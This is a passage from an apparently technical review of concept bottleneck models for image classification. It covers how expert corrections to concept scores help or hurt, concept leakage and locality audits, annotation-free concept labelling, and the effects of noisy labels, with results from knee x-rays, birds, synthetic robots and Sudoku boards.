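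Concept labels can also reduce the number of images a model needs. With about a quarter of the knee x-rays, the sequential CBM did as well as the end-to-end network did with all of them. Each x-ray needed eleven labels instead of one, so the smaller set contained almost three times as many labels as the full set. Koh and colleagues argue that this can be worthwhile in medicine, where adding a new patient may be expensive but a radiologist who is already reading an x-ray can note a few more features with little extra work. They found no comparable reduction in images for the bird task.

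Koh and colleagues tested whether concepts could be recovered from an already trained end-to-end network. They used linear probes, which predict a concept from a weighted sum of the network's internal values. On a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of about 1, the probes' average error on knee concepts was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the CBMs. On bird concepts, the probes were wrong about 9 percent of the time and the CBMs about 3 percent. If people know in advance which concepts they want to read, training the network on those concepts works better than looking for them afterward.

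### Corrections copied from the records

Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing predicted concept values with the values recorded in the dataset. They corrected the knee concepts in a fixed order, starting with the one whose correction had helped most on a separate set of x-rays. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 grades. Without corrections, the independent CBM did slightly worse than the others, but it did best once all ten concepts were correct because its label predictor was trained on true concept values.

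Correction did not always help. In a joint CBM with a very low weight on the concept loss (λ = 0.01 instead of 1), replacing the knee concepts with their true values slightly increased the error, because the model's scores did not match the named concepts closely enough. Corrections also helped less when the researchers replaced the three-layer label predictor with a linear one, although the two models were about equally accurate before correction. Koh and colleagues could not explain this result, which is awkward because linear label predictors are the easiest for people to understand. Good task and concept accuracy therefore do not guarantee that corrections will work, so developers have to test corrections separately.

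Koh and colleagues took the knee results as a hint that a radiologist working with a CBM might outperform either one alone, but wrote that only careful studies with people could settle it. The experiment used recorded values instead of a radiologist's corrections, and these are an imperfect substitute because some of them depend on the grade being predicted. Some of the zeros for spurs and sclerosis mean only that the participant's knees had never reached grade 2, so correcting a score to one of these zeros gives the model information about the grade. Nobody has measured how much of the improvement comes from this.

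The problem is worse for birds, where the recorded value is the majority vote for the species. Every correction therefore gives the model information about the species, even if the photograph doesn't show the corrected concept. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) found that correcting all the concepts reduced the error on birds to zero. On SkinCon, a set of skin images whose concepts can differ between patients with the same diagnosis, the error stayed at about 29 percent. Corrections to sequential and joint CBMs on SkinCon even increased the error.

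Because of the majority vote, a user's accurate correction can also lead to a wrong prediction. Most photographs of black terns in the bird dataset show black underparts, but a few show white ones. Shin and colleagues found that for a tern with white underparts, entering the true value can lead to the wrong species, while the false value "black" leads to the right one.

Another convention made the simulations understate the benefit of correction. When part of a bird was hidden in the photograph, Koh and colleagues entered zero for that part's concepts. But a zero for "black wing" means that the wing is some other colour, when a branch may be covering it. Shin and colleagues tried this convention on photographs for which a CBM had already predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. As they replaced more concepts this way, the error rose to more than seven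 times its original level.

The order of the corrections also matters. Koh and colleagues corrected bird concepts in random order and had to correct several groups, such as all the wing colours, before accuracy improved much. Shin and colleagues needed 43 random corrections per photograph to halve the error, but only 12 when they started with the concepts the model was least certain about. An expert's time is expensive, so the order may determine whether correction is practical.

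Real experts are also sometimes wrong or unsure. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, let simulated users correct concepts with a probability instead of a definite yes or no, as a doctor might for a faint lung lesion. Models trained on definite labels gained much less from these corrections than from definite ones, even when the uncertainty was small. Training on uncertain labels recovered some of the benefit, but too much uncertainty during training was harmful. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that corrections also helped less when the concept annotations contained errors, whichever of six methods chose the concepts to correct. Even correcting every concept did not make up for this loss.

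Researchers still simulate corrections in much the same way. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces predicted concepts with their recorded values and reports that accuracy rises steadily. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a system that writes a caption for each image and classifies the caption. In its test of "human intervention", adding a concept from the correct class to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the classes the model most often got wrong. But a person who could choose that concept would usually already know the correct class.

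None of these simulations can show whether people notice a wrong score, correct it, or make a better decision afterwards. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested 705 real users and found that they benefited, but only under certain conditions.

### Correcting a network that has no bottleneck

An end-to-end network has no concept scores for a user to overwrite. Marcinkevičs, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a way to correct one anyway, using a probe q that predicts concepts from the network's internal values z. When a user supplies corrected concepts c′, a program searches for new internal values z′ that minimise

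λ · ConceptLoss(q(z′), c′) + distance(z, z′).

The first term pushes the probe's output towards the user's correction, and the second keeps the new values close to the old ones. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The rest of the network then computes a new label from z′.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the layer holds only two values, 2 and 1, and the probe subtracts the second from the first. The result is 1, and a positive result means "spur", so the probe reports a spur. The user says there is none, and the program changes the values to the nearest pair that gives −1, which is 1 and 2. If the rest of the network doubles the first value and adds the second, its output falls from 5 to 4. If it adds the two values, its output stays at 3 and the correction has no effect. A probe can therefore read a concept correctly even though the network does not use it for the label. To address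 this, Marcinkevičs and colleagues also retrained the later layers on edited values, so that corrections would improve the label.

Corrections improved the networks' results on animal photographs even without this retraining. On two large collections of chest x-rays, corrections helped only after the researchers retrained the networks, which then outperformed CBMs. The retrained networks did better even before any correction, with AUCs of 0.819 and 0.808 on the two collections, against 0.786 and 0.765 for the CBMs. The researchers also built CBMs on top of already trained networks, but correcting these either had no effect on the x-ray results or made them worse.

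These corrections were also simulated, using concept labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. They still weaken the case for CBMs, because they show that a model can respond to corrections without a bottleneck. A CBM still has the advantage that its label follows from scores people can read, while the retrained network can use anything in the x-ray. On one of the two collections, the network's probe also predicted the concepts less accurately than the CBM did (an AUC of 0.668 against 0.723), so a doctor would have a less reliable list to check.

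### Robots that follow a known rule

When correction fails on real data, it is hard to tell whether the model, the concept list or the annotations caused the failure, because nobody knows the true rule linking concepts to labels. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Measuring What Matters* by inventing the rule. Their task is to sort pictures of cartoon robots into two types, Glorps and Drents.

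A robot gets 6 points each for a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears, and 8 points for pointy feet. It loses 3 points for knees and 2 for elbows. Robots with more than 16.5 points are almost always Glorps, and the rest are almost always Drents. A robot with a round head, a round body and antennae has 18 points, so it is almost certainly a Glorp. With knees, it would have 15 points and almost certainly be a Drent. A model given every feature would be right 99 percent of the time.

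The models receive images of only 32 by 32 pixels, in which the knees are so hard to make out that the concept encoder's predictions are only guesses. This simulates a situation in which people often hope CBMs will help, where an expert can fill in what the model misses.

Skirzyński and colleagues compared several lists of concepts. One contains seven features, which are all those in the rule except the elbows. A second contains concepts that annotators might write down after looking at the training pictures. Feet come in ten shapes, five pointy and five flat, but only six appear in those pictures. The second list has a separate concept for each of the six shapes and no general concept for pointy feet. All ten shapes are equally common in the test pictures, so 40 percent of the test robots have feet that no concept on the list describes.

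For the other three lists, a language model and CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, did some or all of the work. For robots whose label a correction is likely to change, the table gives the CBM's accuracy when true values replace its predictions. The end-to-end network's accuracy was 88 percent.

| Concept list | No correction | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All concepts |
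|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features from the rule | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Annotators' list | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| Annotators' list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% |
| Concepts written by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.3% | 64.1% |
| Single words chosen by CLIP | 74.2% | 71.1% | 68.6% | 68.4% |

With the features from the rule, the corrected CBM beat the end-to-end network by over 4 percentage points, and correcting at most one concept per robot gave almost all of the gain. With the annotators' list, it stayed about 2 points below the network even after every concept was correct. It correctly classified 92 percent of the robots with familiar feet, but only 77 percent of the others. Nobody can correct a concept that isn't on the list, and the annotators couldn't tell from their pictures that the list was incomplete.

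Espinosa Zarlenga argues that models that let extra information past the concepts should solve this. A concept embedding model with the annotators' list was right 85.8 percent of the time before correction, compared with 77.6 percent for the strict CBM. But it reached only 87.6 percent with every concept corrected and never outperformed the end-to-end network. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could tell from the model's vectors whether the feet were pointy with 99 percent accuracy. A probe trained on the familiar shapes was only 30 to 90 percent accurate, depending on the training run. The vectors contained the missing information, but in a form that the label predictor had not learned to use.

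Being able to read a CBM's weights can also lead a developer to make a mistake. Some developers force weights to agree with expert opinion, for example by preventing a symptom from lowering the estimated risk. Skirzyński and colleagues prevented the weight for knees from being negative, which a developer could plausibly do because both types of robot can have knees and the encoder can't detect them. Training then set the weight to zero. The model became more accurate before corrections, since it no longer relied on guesses about knees, so an accuracy test without corrections would have shown only the improvement. But correcting every concept then added only 1 or 2 points instead of about 8, because the model ignored the concept that most often needed correcting.

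### Why correcting machine-made concepts did harm

With all three machine-made concept lists, supplying the true answers made the CBM less accurate. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the experiment using the model's own answers instead. They entered "yes" if the model predicted that a concept was probably present and "no" otherwise. This keeps every answer the same but replaces the model's graded score with a standard value for "yes" or "no".

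The table shows how the CBM's accuracy changed on the robots they corrected, averaged over correcting up to one concept, up to three concepts, and all concepts.

| Concept list | Model's own answers | True values |
|---|---|---|
| Features from the rule | 0.0 points | +25.4 points |
| Annotators' list | 0.0 points | +27.7 points |
| Annotators' list, labelled by CLIP | −11.3 points | −14.7 points |
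| Concepts written by a language model | −7.8 points | −7.8 points |
| Single words chosen by CLIP | −5.2 points | −5.2 points |

Most or all of the harm came from replacing the graded score, not from the new answer. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that the label predictor relied on leakage, so any correction erased information it needed, as in the referral example. The test does not fully rule out another cause. The standard values lie near the extremes of each score's usual range, so several of them together may form a combination that was rare in the label predictor's training data. Either way, a user can make the model's answer worse simply by confirming concepts it had already predicted.

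The pattern also appeared on two real datasets. On Derm7pt, a set of skin images with seven features annotated by clinicians, correcting every concept raised a CBM's accuracy from 69.0 to 83.8 percent. An annotation-free CBM started at 69.7 percent, fell to 60.0 percent after two corrections and ended at 68.8 percent.

Without corrections, an annotation-free CBM was 84.8 percent accurate on 25 bird species, compared with 39.6 percent for one trained with human annotations. Correcting all the concepts lowered the annotation-free model's accuracy to 44.5 percent and raised the other's to 70.6 percent. These figures come from a single training run. The human-annotated model had low initial accuracy partly because the researchers used the crowdworkers' original labels for each photograph instead of a vote across each species.

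### Two correctors with the same average accuracy

Skirzyński and colleagues also replaced the perfect corrector with two imperfect ones. One was a simulated expert that was 80 percent accurate on every concept. The other was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model well behind today's best, which received a larger version of the picture and was about 80 percent accurate overall.

With the features from the rule and at most one correction per robot, the expert raised the CBM's accuracy from 84.5 to 88.6 percent, while the language model lowered it to 83.9 percent. Across the two human-made lists, the expert achieved 42 percent of the gain from perfect corrections and the language model 11 percent.

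The difference came from the two correctors' answers about knees. The language model was right about knees only half the time, no better than the encoder it was supposed to correct, but it made up for this on concepts that rarely needed correcting. When the researchers swapped only the correctors' answers about knees, the results swapped too, with the language model reaching 88.5 percent and the expert 84.0 percent.

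A stronger language model might see the knees, so the 11 percent is weak evidence about current systems. But the same problem could affect a human corrector. Correction helps only where the corrector is more reliable than the encoder, and an average over all concepts can hide the ones where it isn't. Real radiologists probably make more mistakes on the features that are hardest to see, which may be the ones the encoder gets wrong too. It is therefore generous to assume that an expert is equally good at every concept.

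Even this expert lowered accuracy by correcting too much, from 88.6 percent with at most one correction to 86.0 percent when replacing every concept. If an encoder is right about head shape 95 percent of the time, replacing its answers with ones that are right 80 percent of the time adds errors. An interface that encourages users to review every concept could therefore be worse than one that asks about a single uncertain concept.

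### Saving work on Sudoku boards

A CBM can also handle routine cases and pass the difficult ones to a person. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this with pictures of completed Sudoku boards, which a model had to classify as valid or invalid. A board is valid if each of its 27 rows, columns and 3-by-3 blocks contains every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once, and these 27 conditions served as the concepts. The boards mixed printed and handwritten digits, and some squares contained small pencil marks.

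Each model could decline to answer when it was uncertain. The researchers set the cut-off so that about 99 percent of the answers it did give would be right. For the remaining boards, a simulated person checked individual conditions, starting with the one expected to affect the model's answer most, until the model was certain enough or the allowed number of checks ran out. The measure of success was

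work saved = share of boards the model labels − average share of the 27 conditions a person checks per board.

On clear images, the CBM labelled 79.8 percent of the boards with no help. Allowing up to three checks on each remaining board raised this to 84.0 percent. The checking effort averaged 2.1 percent over all boards, so the work saved was 81.9 percent. With unlimited checks, the model labelled 88.5 percent of the boards, but the checking effort rose to 14.0 percent and the work saved fell to 74.5 percent. Results varied a lot between training runs, so these differences may be due to chance.

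The end-to-end network labelled only 2.6 percent of the boards at the same standard. This gap is partly due to the setup. There were only 600 training boards, and the CBM received 27 concept labels for each. Its encoder was also built to pool the digits of each row, column and block, while the end-to-end network had to learn which squares belonged together. The comparison shows how useful it is to build in knowledge of a task, which is easy when the rules are as clear as those of Sudoku.

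Even with every condition checked, the CBM still could not classify about 42 percent of the boards it had initially declined to classify. Its label predictor had learned from examples how the conditions combine, and on average it gave invalid boards with two broken conditions an 89 percent probability of being valid. A developer who knows the rule can avoid this by writing the rule into the model. In a separate test with 30 percent of the training labels deliberately wrong, a CBM with the rule written in lost no accuracy, while one that learned the rule lost about five points and the end-to-end network lost about twenty.

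### How small errors add up

A valid board gets the wrong label if the model misjudges even one of its 27 conditions and does not pass the board to a person. If each condition has an independent probability ε of being wrong, the share of boards with at least one error is

1 − (1 − ε)^27.

With an error rate of 1 percent per condition, 24 percent of boards contain at least one mistake. With an error rate of 3 percent, which means a concept accuracy of 97 percent, 56 percent of boards do.

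The errors in the experiment clustered on fewer boards than the formula predicts for independent errors, because one misread digit can make the CBM misjudge a row, a column and a block together. On clear images, the CBM misjudged 2.5 percent of the conditions, which affected 25 percent of the boards, compared with a predicted 50 percent. On blurrier images, it misjudged 7.7 percent, which affected 59 percent of the boards, compared with a predicted 88 percent. Still, the blurrier images reduced the share of boards the CBM labelled without help from 79.8 to 58.8 percent.

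The effect of such errors on the label depends on how the model combines the concepts. By the same formula, if ten knee concepts had independent error rates of 3 percent, 26 percent of x-rays would have at least one error. But when the label depends on a weighted sum of concepts, as it does for the robots, a single error often leaves it unchanged. Skirzyński and colleagues expect their Sudoku results to apply to tasks such as checking official documents, where many conditions must all hold.

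### A few datasets behind most of the evidence

Skirzyński and colleagues also counted the datasets used in 123 papers on CBMs published since 2020. The bird dataset appears in 72, or 59 percent. The next most common are a set of animal photographs (22 papers), a set of celebrity faces (21) and SkinCon (15). Only six papers used the knee x-rays, even though the knee is the standard example of why CBMs would be useful.

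They judged that five of the ten most popular datasets, including the top three, have no clear practical use for corrected concepts. One common task, for instance, is to predict whether a face is attractive from features such as a smile, and it is hard to say who would benefit from correcting the model's prediction of a smile. Many of the datasets also have concept labels that are noisy, missing or subjective. A method that does well in dozens of papers may therefore have been shown to work mainly on bird images whose concept labels were set by a vote for each species.

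Synthetic tasks let researchers change one thing at a time, so the robot experiments give good evidence that a missing concept or an unreliable corrector can cancel the benefit of a bottleneck. They cannot show how often this happens in hospitals, because the researchers chose which foot shapes to leave out and how often the expert was right. Skirzyński and colleagues warn that the accuracies and savings they report may be higher than those on real data. To predict the benefit for knee x-rays, a hospital would have to measure how often its radiologists are right about the concepts its model gets wrong.

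## Audits of whether concept scores mean what their names say

In an invented set of 1,000 bird photographs, 500 birds have yellow beaks and 500 have black ones, and in each group 480 have wings of the same colour as the beak. An encoder that uses only the beak gets the wing colour right in 960 photographs, so its concept accuracy for "yellow wing" is 96 percent. Its wing score stays the same when a branch hides the wing. It is wrong about the 40 birds whose wings don't match their beaks, where a separate wing score would be most useful. A user who sees high scores for "yellow beak" and "yellow wing" will count them as two pieces of evidence, although both scores come from the beak.

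Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, proved a general version. Suppose that s clues from other concepts each occur in at least a share β of the images, and that each clue, when it occurs, predicts the wing colour correctly with probability at least 1 − α. Some encoder can then predict the wing colour from the clues alone, with an error of at most

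α + (1 − β)^s.

If ten independent clues each occur in 30 percent of images and are right 98 percent of the time, the bound is 0.02 + 0.7^10, or about 5 percent.

The usual bird dataset (CUB) is an extreme case because a majority vote gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared these species-level labels with the crowdworkers' original labels for each photograph and found that the two agree only about 82 percent of the time. A CBM trained on the species-level labels matched those labels 95 percent of the time. To do so, it probably had to predict what is typical of the species even where the photograph shows something else. Some of the disagreement between the two sets of labels must come from crowdworkers' mistakes, but agreement rose only to about 84 percent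 when the researchers kept just the labels the workers were sure of.

### Saliency maps and a bottleneck of one

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) used saliency maps to see which pixels influenced each concept score. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the legs with all three saliency methods. Joint and independent CBMs both had this problem. Independent CBMs learn concepts without the label loss, so that loss was not the only cause.

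These are a few example pictures. Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspected that existing saliency methods might not suit concept bottlenecks. Their main method, Integrated Gradients, multiplies gradients by pixel values, and methods of this kind had mixed results in Adebayo and colleagues' tests.

In an experiment on knee x-rays that doesn't depend on saliency maps, they trained CBMs with only one of the ten knee concepts at a time. A label predictor that received the true value of that concept had an error of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. Sequential CBMs did about as well, at 0.56 to 0.76. Joint CBMs had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 that they reached with all ten concepts. The single score therefore held most of the information that the joint model used to predict the grade, whichever concept it was named after. The leakage into each score may be smaller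 with ten concepts, because a single score has to carry all the information that the label predictor uses.

### Changing the rest of the image

A more direct test is to change part of an image and measure how the concept's score changes. Raman and colleagues call a model local if a concept's score depends only on the region that shows the concept, and they tested for locality in three ways.

In the first test, a program could alter everything outside the region without restriction, and it searched for the alteration that moved the score most. The images contained triangles and squares, and the shape in one place gave no information about the shape in another, so the models had no correlation to exploit. All the models identified every shape correctly, yet the program could move their scores, which range from 0 to 1, by at least 0.4 on average and by more than 0.9 in encoders with seven layers.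 Deeper encoders did worse even with the same number of parameters. The test shows that a score can depend on irrelevant pixels, but it does not show that scores usually do, because the altered images need not resemble any that a model would receive in use.

The second test compared real images that had the same value for one concept but differed in others, and recorded the largest gap between their scores. Training on more varied combinations of concepts narrowed the gap. For the shapes, it fell to 0.06 once the training data included half of the available combinations. This suggests that collecting more images of birds whose wings and beaks don't match could remedy the beak problem.

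In the third test, the researchers blacked out the part of the image showing either the concept or an unrelated concept. COCO is a set of photographs of everyday scenes, with concepts such as "bowl" and "spoon".

| Model | Average change in score, own part covered | Average change in score, unrelated part covered |
|---|---|---|
| CBM, birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free CBM, birds | 0.053 | 0.052 |
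| Concept embedding model, birds | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CBM, COCO | 0.144 | 0.095 |

On birds, the models' scores changed by almost the same amount whichever part the researchers covered. With the tail blacked out, a model still predicted the tail's colour, apparently from the head and body. Raman and colleagues suggest that newer designs such as concept embedding models ease the problem. But covering the relevant part also changed those models' scores less, so they seem to respond less to any covering.

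A birdwatcher would also guess a hidden tail's colour from the rest of the bird, and would often be right. Raman and colleagues object that a score based on such a guess can't explain a prediction, because the score no longer depends on whether the concept is present. The score also becomes unreliable when the bird's other parts change.

A model may react to a black patch itself, since such patches are unusual in photographs. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the parts instead and got a similar result. Blurring the named part lowered a concept embedding model's score by 0.034 on average, only 0.017 more than blurring a random area did. Yet the blur changed the predicted species in 19 percent of cases, so the model was using the blurred part to predict the species, even though its concept scores barely changed. *SUB* (2025) also avoids patches, by using an image generator to draw birds of known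 species with one colour, shape or pattern replaced, so that the concept can no longer be inferred from the species.

### Encoders that see one patch at a time

Saralajew and colleagues built encoders in which each concept score comes from a single small, square patch of the image, so the encoder cannot use the whole bird to score the tail. To measure how much the concept scores revealed about the species, they then fitted a linear model that predicted the species from the scores.

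| What each score can draw on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| A patch 33 pixels wide | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| A patch 17 pixels wide | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| A patch 9 pixels wide | 76.2% | 15.9% |

For comparison, the best classifier given the crowdworkers' original labels for each photograph identified 37.5 percent of the species. The 33-pixel encoder's scores therefore revealed about as much as the named concepts do, and most of the ordinary encoder's advantage came from outside the patch. Some of that advantage may be legitimate, because a patch can be too small to show a shape or a pattern.

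The patches also showed the researchers where each score came from. When they trained the 33-pixel encoder on the species labels, the patch behind a head concept was near the head in 80 percent of cases, but the patch behind a body concept was near the body in only 18 percent. The encoder often used the head instead, which is the best guide to the species. Training on the original labels raised the figure for body concepts to 46 percent, but it was still only 8 percent for tails and 4 percent for legs. Limiting an encoder to small patches is therefore not enough if it can predict the labels by recognising the species.

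### How annotation-free models get their concepts

People had supplied the concept labels in all of these tests except the label-free row. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) breaks the construction of annotation-free CBMs into steps.

To name the concepts, a developer asks a language model which features would help to identify each class, then filters the answers. For the 200 bird species, this produced 370 concepts in one system and at least 2,000 in another, compared with the 112 that people had annotated. Some of the generated concepts cannot appear in a photograph, such as "loud, rasping voice", and others have nothing to do with birds, such as "a trackpad or mouse".

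**Scoring the images.** The image-text model CLIP turns the image into one list of numbers, u, and the concept's name into another, v. The concept's score is the cosine similarity,

(u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the image is (0.8, 0.6) and "yellow wing" is (0.6, 0.8), the score is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. If "hooked beak" is (−0.6, 0.8), its score is 0. Nothing in this calculation checks whether the bird has a hooked beak. It measures only how close CLIP's training has placed the picture and the phrase.

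**Building the encoder.** The main versions differ most in this step:

- A post-hoc CBM adds concepts to a finished network without retraining it. It finds a direction in the network's internal values for each concept, either from a separate set of annotated images or from CLIP's representation of the name.
- The system in *Language in a Bottle* (2022) trains no encoder and uses CLIP's scores directly.
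- A label-free CBM trains a layer on top of another network to reproduce CLIP's scores.
- *VLG-CBM* (2024) uses Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for whatever a phrase describes and draws a box around it. The detections become yes-or-no labels for training the encoder, and the boxes help to filter out poor ones.

The developer trains a linear layer, called the label predictor, to predict the ordinary class labels from the concept scores. A penalty on the weights usually sets most of them to zero, so each class has a short list of concepts a person can read.

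Discover-then-Name finds features first and names them afterwards. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds CLIP's numerical representations from a few active features at a time, and then gives each feature the name whose representation in CLIP is closest. CLIP uses these features, but a developer can't choose them in advance, and the closest available name may still describe a feature poorly. Debole and colleagues left this method out of their tests because it can't work from a fixed list of concepts.

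### How good the machine-made labels are

Debole and colleagues gave every system the same human-written list of concepts to test the labels separately from the names. They measured precision, the share of a model's "yes" labels that were right, and recall, the share of true cases that the model labeled "yes".

On images of birds, Grounding DINO reached 97 percent precision and 90 percent recall, while CLIP reached 53 and 58 percent. On photographs of celebrities, neither model exceeded 69 percent on either measure, nor did LLaVA, a small model that answers questions about images. On computer-drawn objects with simple shapes and colours, CLIP did best overall, with 32 percent precision and 30 percent recall. The researchers suspect that these drawings are too unlike the models' training images.

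The good results on birds may be partly an artefact, because the researchers' prompt for LLaVA, modelled on the one in *VLG-CBM*, included the class of the image. A model given the species can match these labels without detecting the feature in the image.

They then trained CBMs on the labels. In each cell below, the first number is the F1 score for the final labels, which combines precision and recall, and the second is the AUC for the concepts. A perfect score on either is 1.

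| Dataset | CBM with human labels | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.69 / 0.91 | 0.68 / 0.25 | 0.60 / 0.79 |
| Celebrities | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.98 / 0.32 |
| Drawn objects | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.52 / 0.24 |

The label-free CBM predicted the final labels as well as the human-labelled one on birds and better on celebrities, but its concepts were far worse. The AUC figures are odd, however, because several independent methods score below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which is unlikely. The numbers would make more sense for a related measure on which guessing scores lower for rarer concepts. The gaps between models are still large enough to support the main finding, that accurate label predictions are no evidence of good concepts.

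The labelling models were all small or old by 2026 standards. Debole and colleagues expected larger models to label better but did not test them because of the cost, so their figures don't show how well the best current models would do.

### Meaningless words as concepts

If the names matter, replacing them with nonsense should make a model much less accurate. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) tested this as part of their CBM-Suite tools, using either random strings such as "psybxtfoxqxlw" or words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law, such as "jurisprudentes". CBMs with either list were still more than 85 percent accurate on photographs from 100 ImageNet categories.

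With enough different concepts, the names make no difference to a label-free CBM's class totals, because each concept score is a weighted sum of the network's internal values and each class total is a weighted sum of the scores. Suppose there are two internal values, a and b, and the concepts are "yellow wing" = a + b and "hooked beak" = a − b. A class with weights 3 and 1 has the total 3(a + b) + (a − b) = 4a + 2b. If the concepts are instead "emperors" = 2a and "magistrate" = b, weights of 2 and 2 give the same total.

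In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) used random directions in a network's internal values as concepts, without basing them on words. As in earlier tests of random concepts, accuracy rose with the number of concepts, and CBMs with real concept names did only slightly better than those with the same number of random concepts. The researchers also showed why a model may need fewer concepts than the network has internal values. If the values follow a pattern, such as the third always being the sum of the first two, two random concepts are enough to recover all three.

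To fix this, Tapli and colleagues put a nonlinear step inside the concept encoder, so that the two layers no longer collapse into one. With this change, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy on the ImageNet categories by about 25 points, which shows that the names now matter. But accuracy with irrelevant concepts was still around 60 percent, when guessing would give 1 percent, so much of it doesn't depend on the names. The nonlinear step also lowered accuracy with relevant concepts from 88.0 to 82.3 percent. Training the model to imitate an ordinary classifier brought it back to about 85.5 percent, though Tapli and colleagues say that somebody should check whether this introduces new leakage.

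They also propose a test for choosing a concept list before training. It takes the 100 highest concept scores for each image, scales them to add up to 1, and computes their entropy. The entropy is low if a few concepts stand out, and reaches its maximum of ln 100, or 4.61, if all 100 are equally strong. With an image-text model called SAIL, the average entropy on the ImageNet categories was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for concepts from Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. With CLIP, which most annotation-free CBMs use, relevant concepts and Roman law came out almost the same, at 4.479 and 4.480. For birds, Roman law had a lower, and so better, entropy with CLIP (4.42) than the human-annotated bird features (4.46). The test is therefore reliable only with image-text models for which it has been shown to work.

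### When the label predictor hides bad concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested for inaccurate concept scores that a flexible label predictor could compensate for. They used simple drawn objects, such as a red striped square, where the correct rule for getting from concepts to the 36 classes is known. After training each CBM, they replaced its label predictor with this rule. If the concept scores measure the concepts they are named after, accuracy should stay the same.

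| Source of the concept training data | Concept accuracy | Accuracy, own label predictor | Accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Correct labels on abstract patterns instead of objects | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

All five models look almost perfect by ordinary accuracy. The last row also shows that concept accuracy can be misleading. Grounding DINO rarely detected the features in these drawings, but any one object lacks most of the listed features, so a model that usually predicts that a feature is absent is usually right.

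The second row shows that random errors did almost no harm. If each label is wrong with probability γ = 0.25, the average label is 1 − γ = 0.75 when the concept is present and γ = 0.25 when it is absent, so an encoder that learns the averages still gives the right answer. Systematic errors don't cancel out. If a labelling model marks "boat" whenever an image contains water, the average label for water without a boat is close to 1, and the encoder learns to detect water.

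### Noisy labels on real photographs

Random errors were far more damaging in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, where researchers randomly flipped concept labels in two sets of photographs. On birds, task accuracy fell from 74.3 percent to 50.4 percent with a fifth of the labels flipped, and to 4.0 percent with two-fifths flipped. On animals, it fell from 86.5 percent to 82.3 percent and 41.9 percent, respectively.

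The two results are compatible because errors cancel only when there are many examples of each concept and the encoder is too simple to memorise individual mistakes. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a simple layer on a frozen network, whereas the bird experiment trained a whole deep network on a few thousand photographs. Also, with γ = 0.4, the averages are only 0.6 and 0.4, which are hard to tell apart when a feature is rare.

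Concept accuracy on birds was a poor indicator of the collapse in task accuracy, falling only from 96.5 to 85.4 percent. The 112 concepts form 28 groups, such as wing colour, and a bird typically has about one concept from each group. Answering "no" for every concept would therefore be right about three-quarters of the time.

Correcting every concept brought accuracy to 99.8 percent for the model trained on clean labels, but to only 53.1 percent for the model trained with 40 percent of the labels flipped. The second model's label predictor had learned the wrong weights, which correcting the concept scores doesn't change. About a quarter of the concepts lost more accuracy than average, and for 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that mattered most to the prediction were among them.

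The researchers propose two repairs. One is sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights w that keep the loss low even after the worst small change ε to them:

minimise over w the maximum of Loss(w + ε), for all ε no larger than a set size.

The first repair is based on the idea that a model fitted closely to individual wrong labels tends to get much worse when its weights change slightly. On birds, this repair raised task accuracy from 50.4 to 54.2 percent with a fifth of the labels flipped. It raised accuracy more, from 74.3 to 79.0 percent, when no labels were flipped, so it seems to improve training in general rather than address noise specifically. The other repair is to correct the least certain concepts first, as Shin and colleagues did, because noise has often damaged these.

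For annotation-free models, *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) combines better concept detection, a penalty on leakage and a more flexible label predictor. In its experiments, only this method reliably benefited from corrections.

### What an audit can certify

An audit can show conclusively that a name is wrong. If the score for tail colour stays the same when the tail disappears, it isn't measuring the tail in that photograph, however accurate it is. A good result is weaker evidence that the name is right, because it covers only the encoder, images and kinds of change that the auditor tried. The shape encoders, for example, made no mistakes on ordinary test images, but a search program could still fool them.

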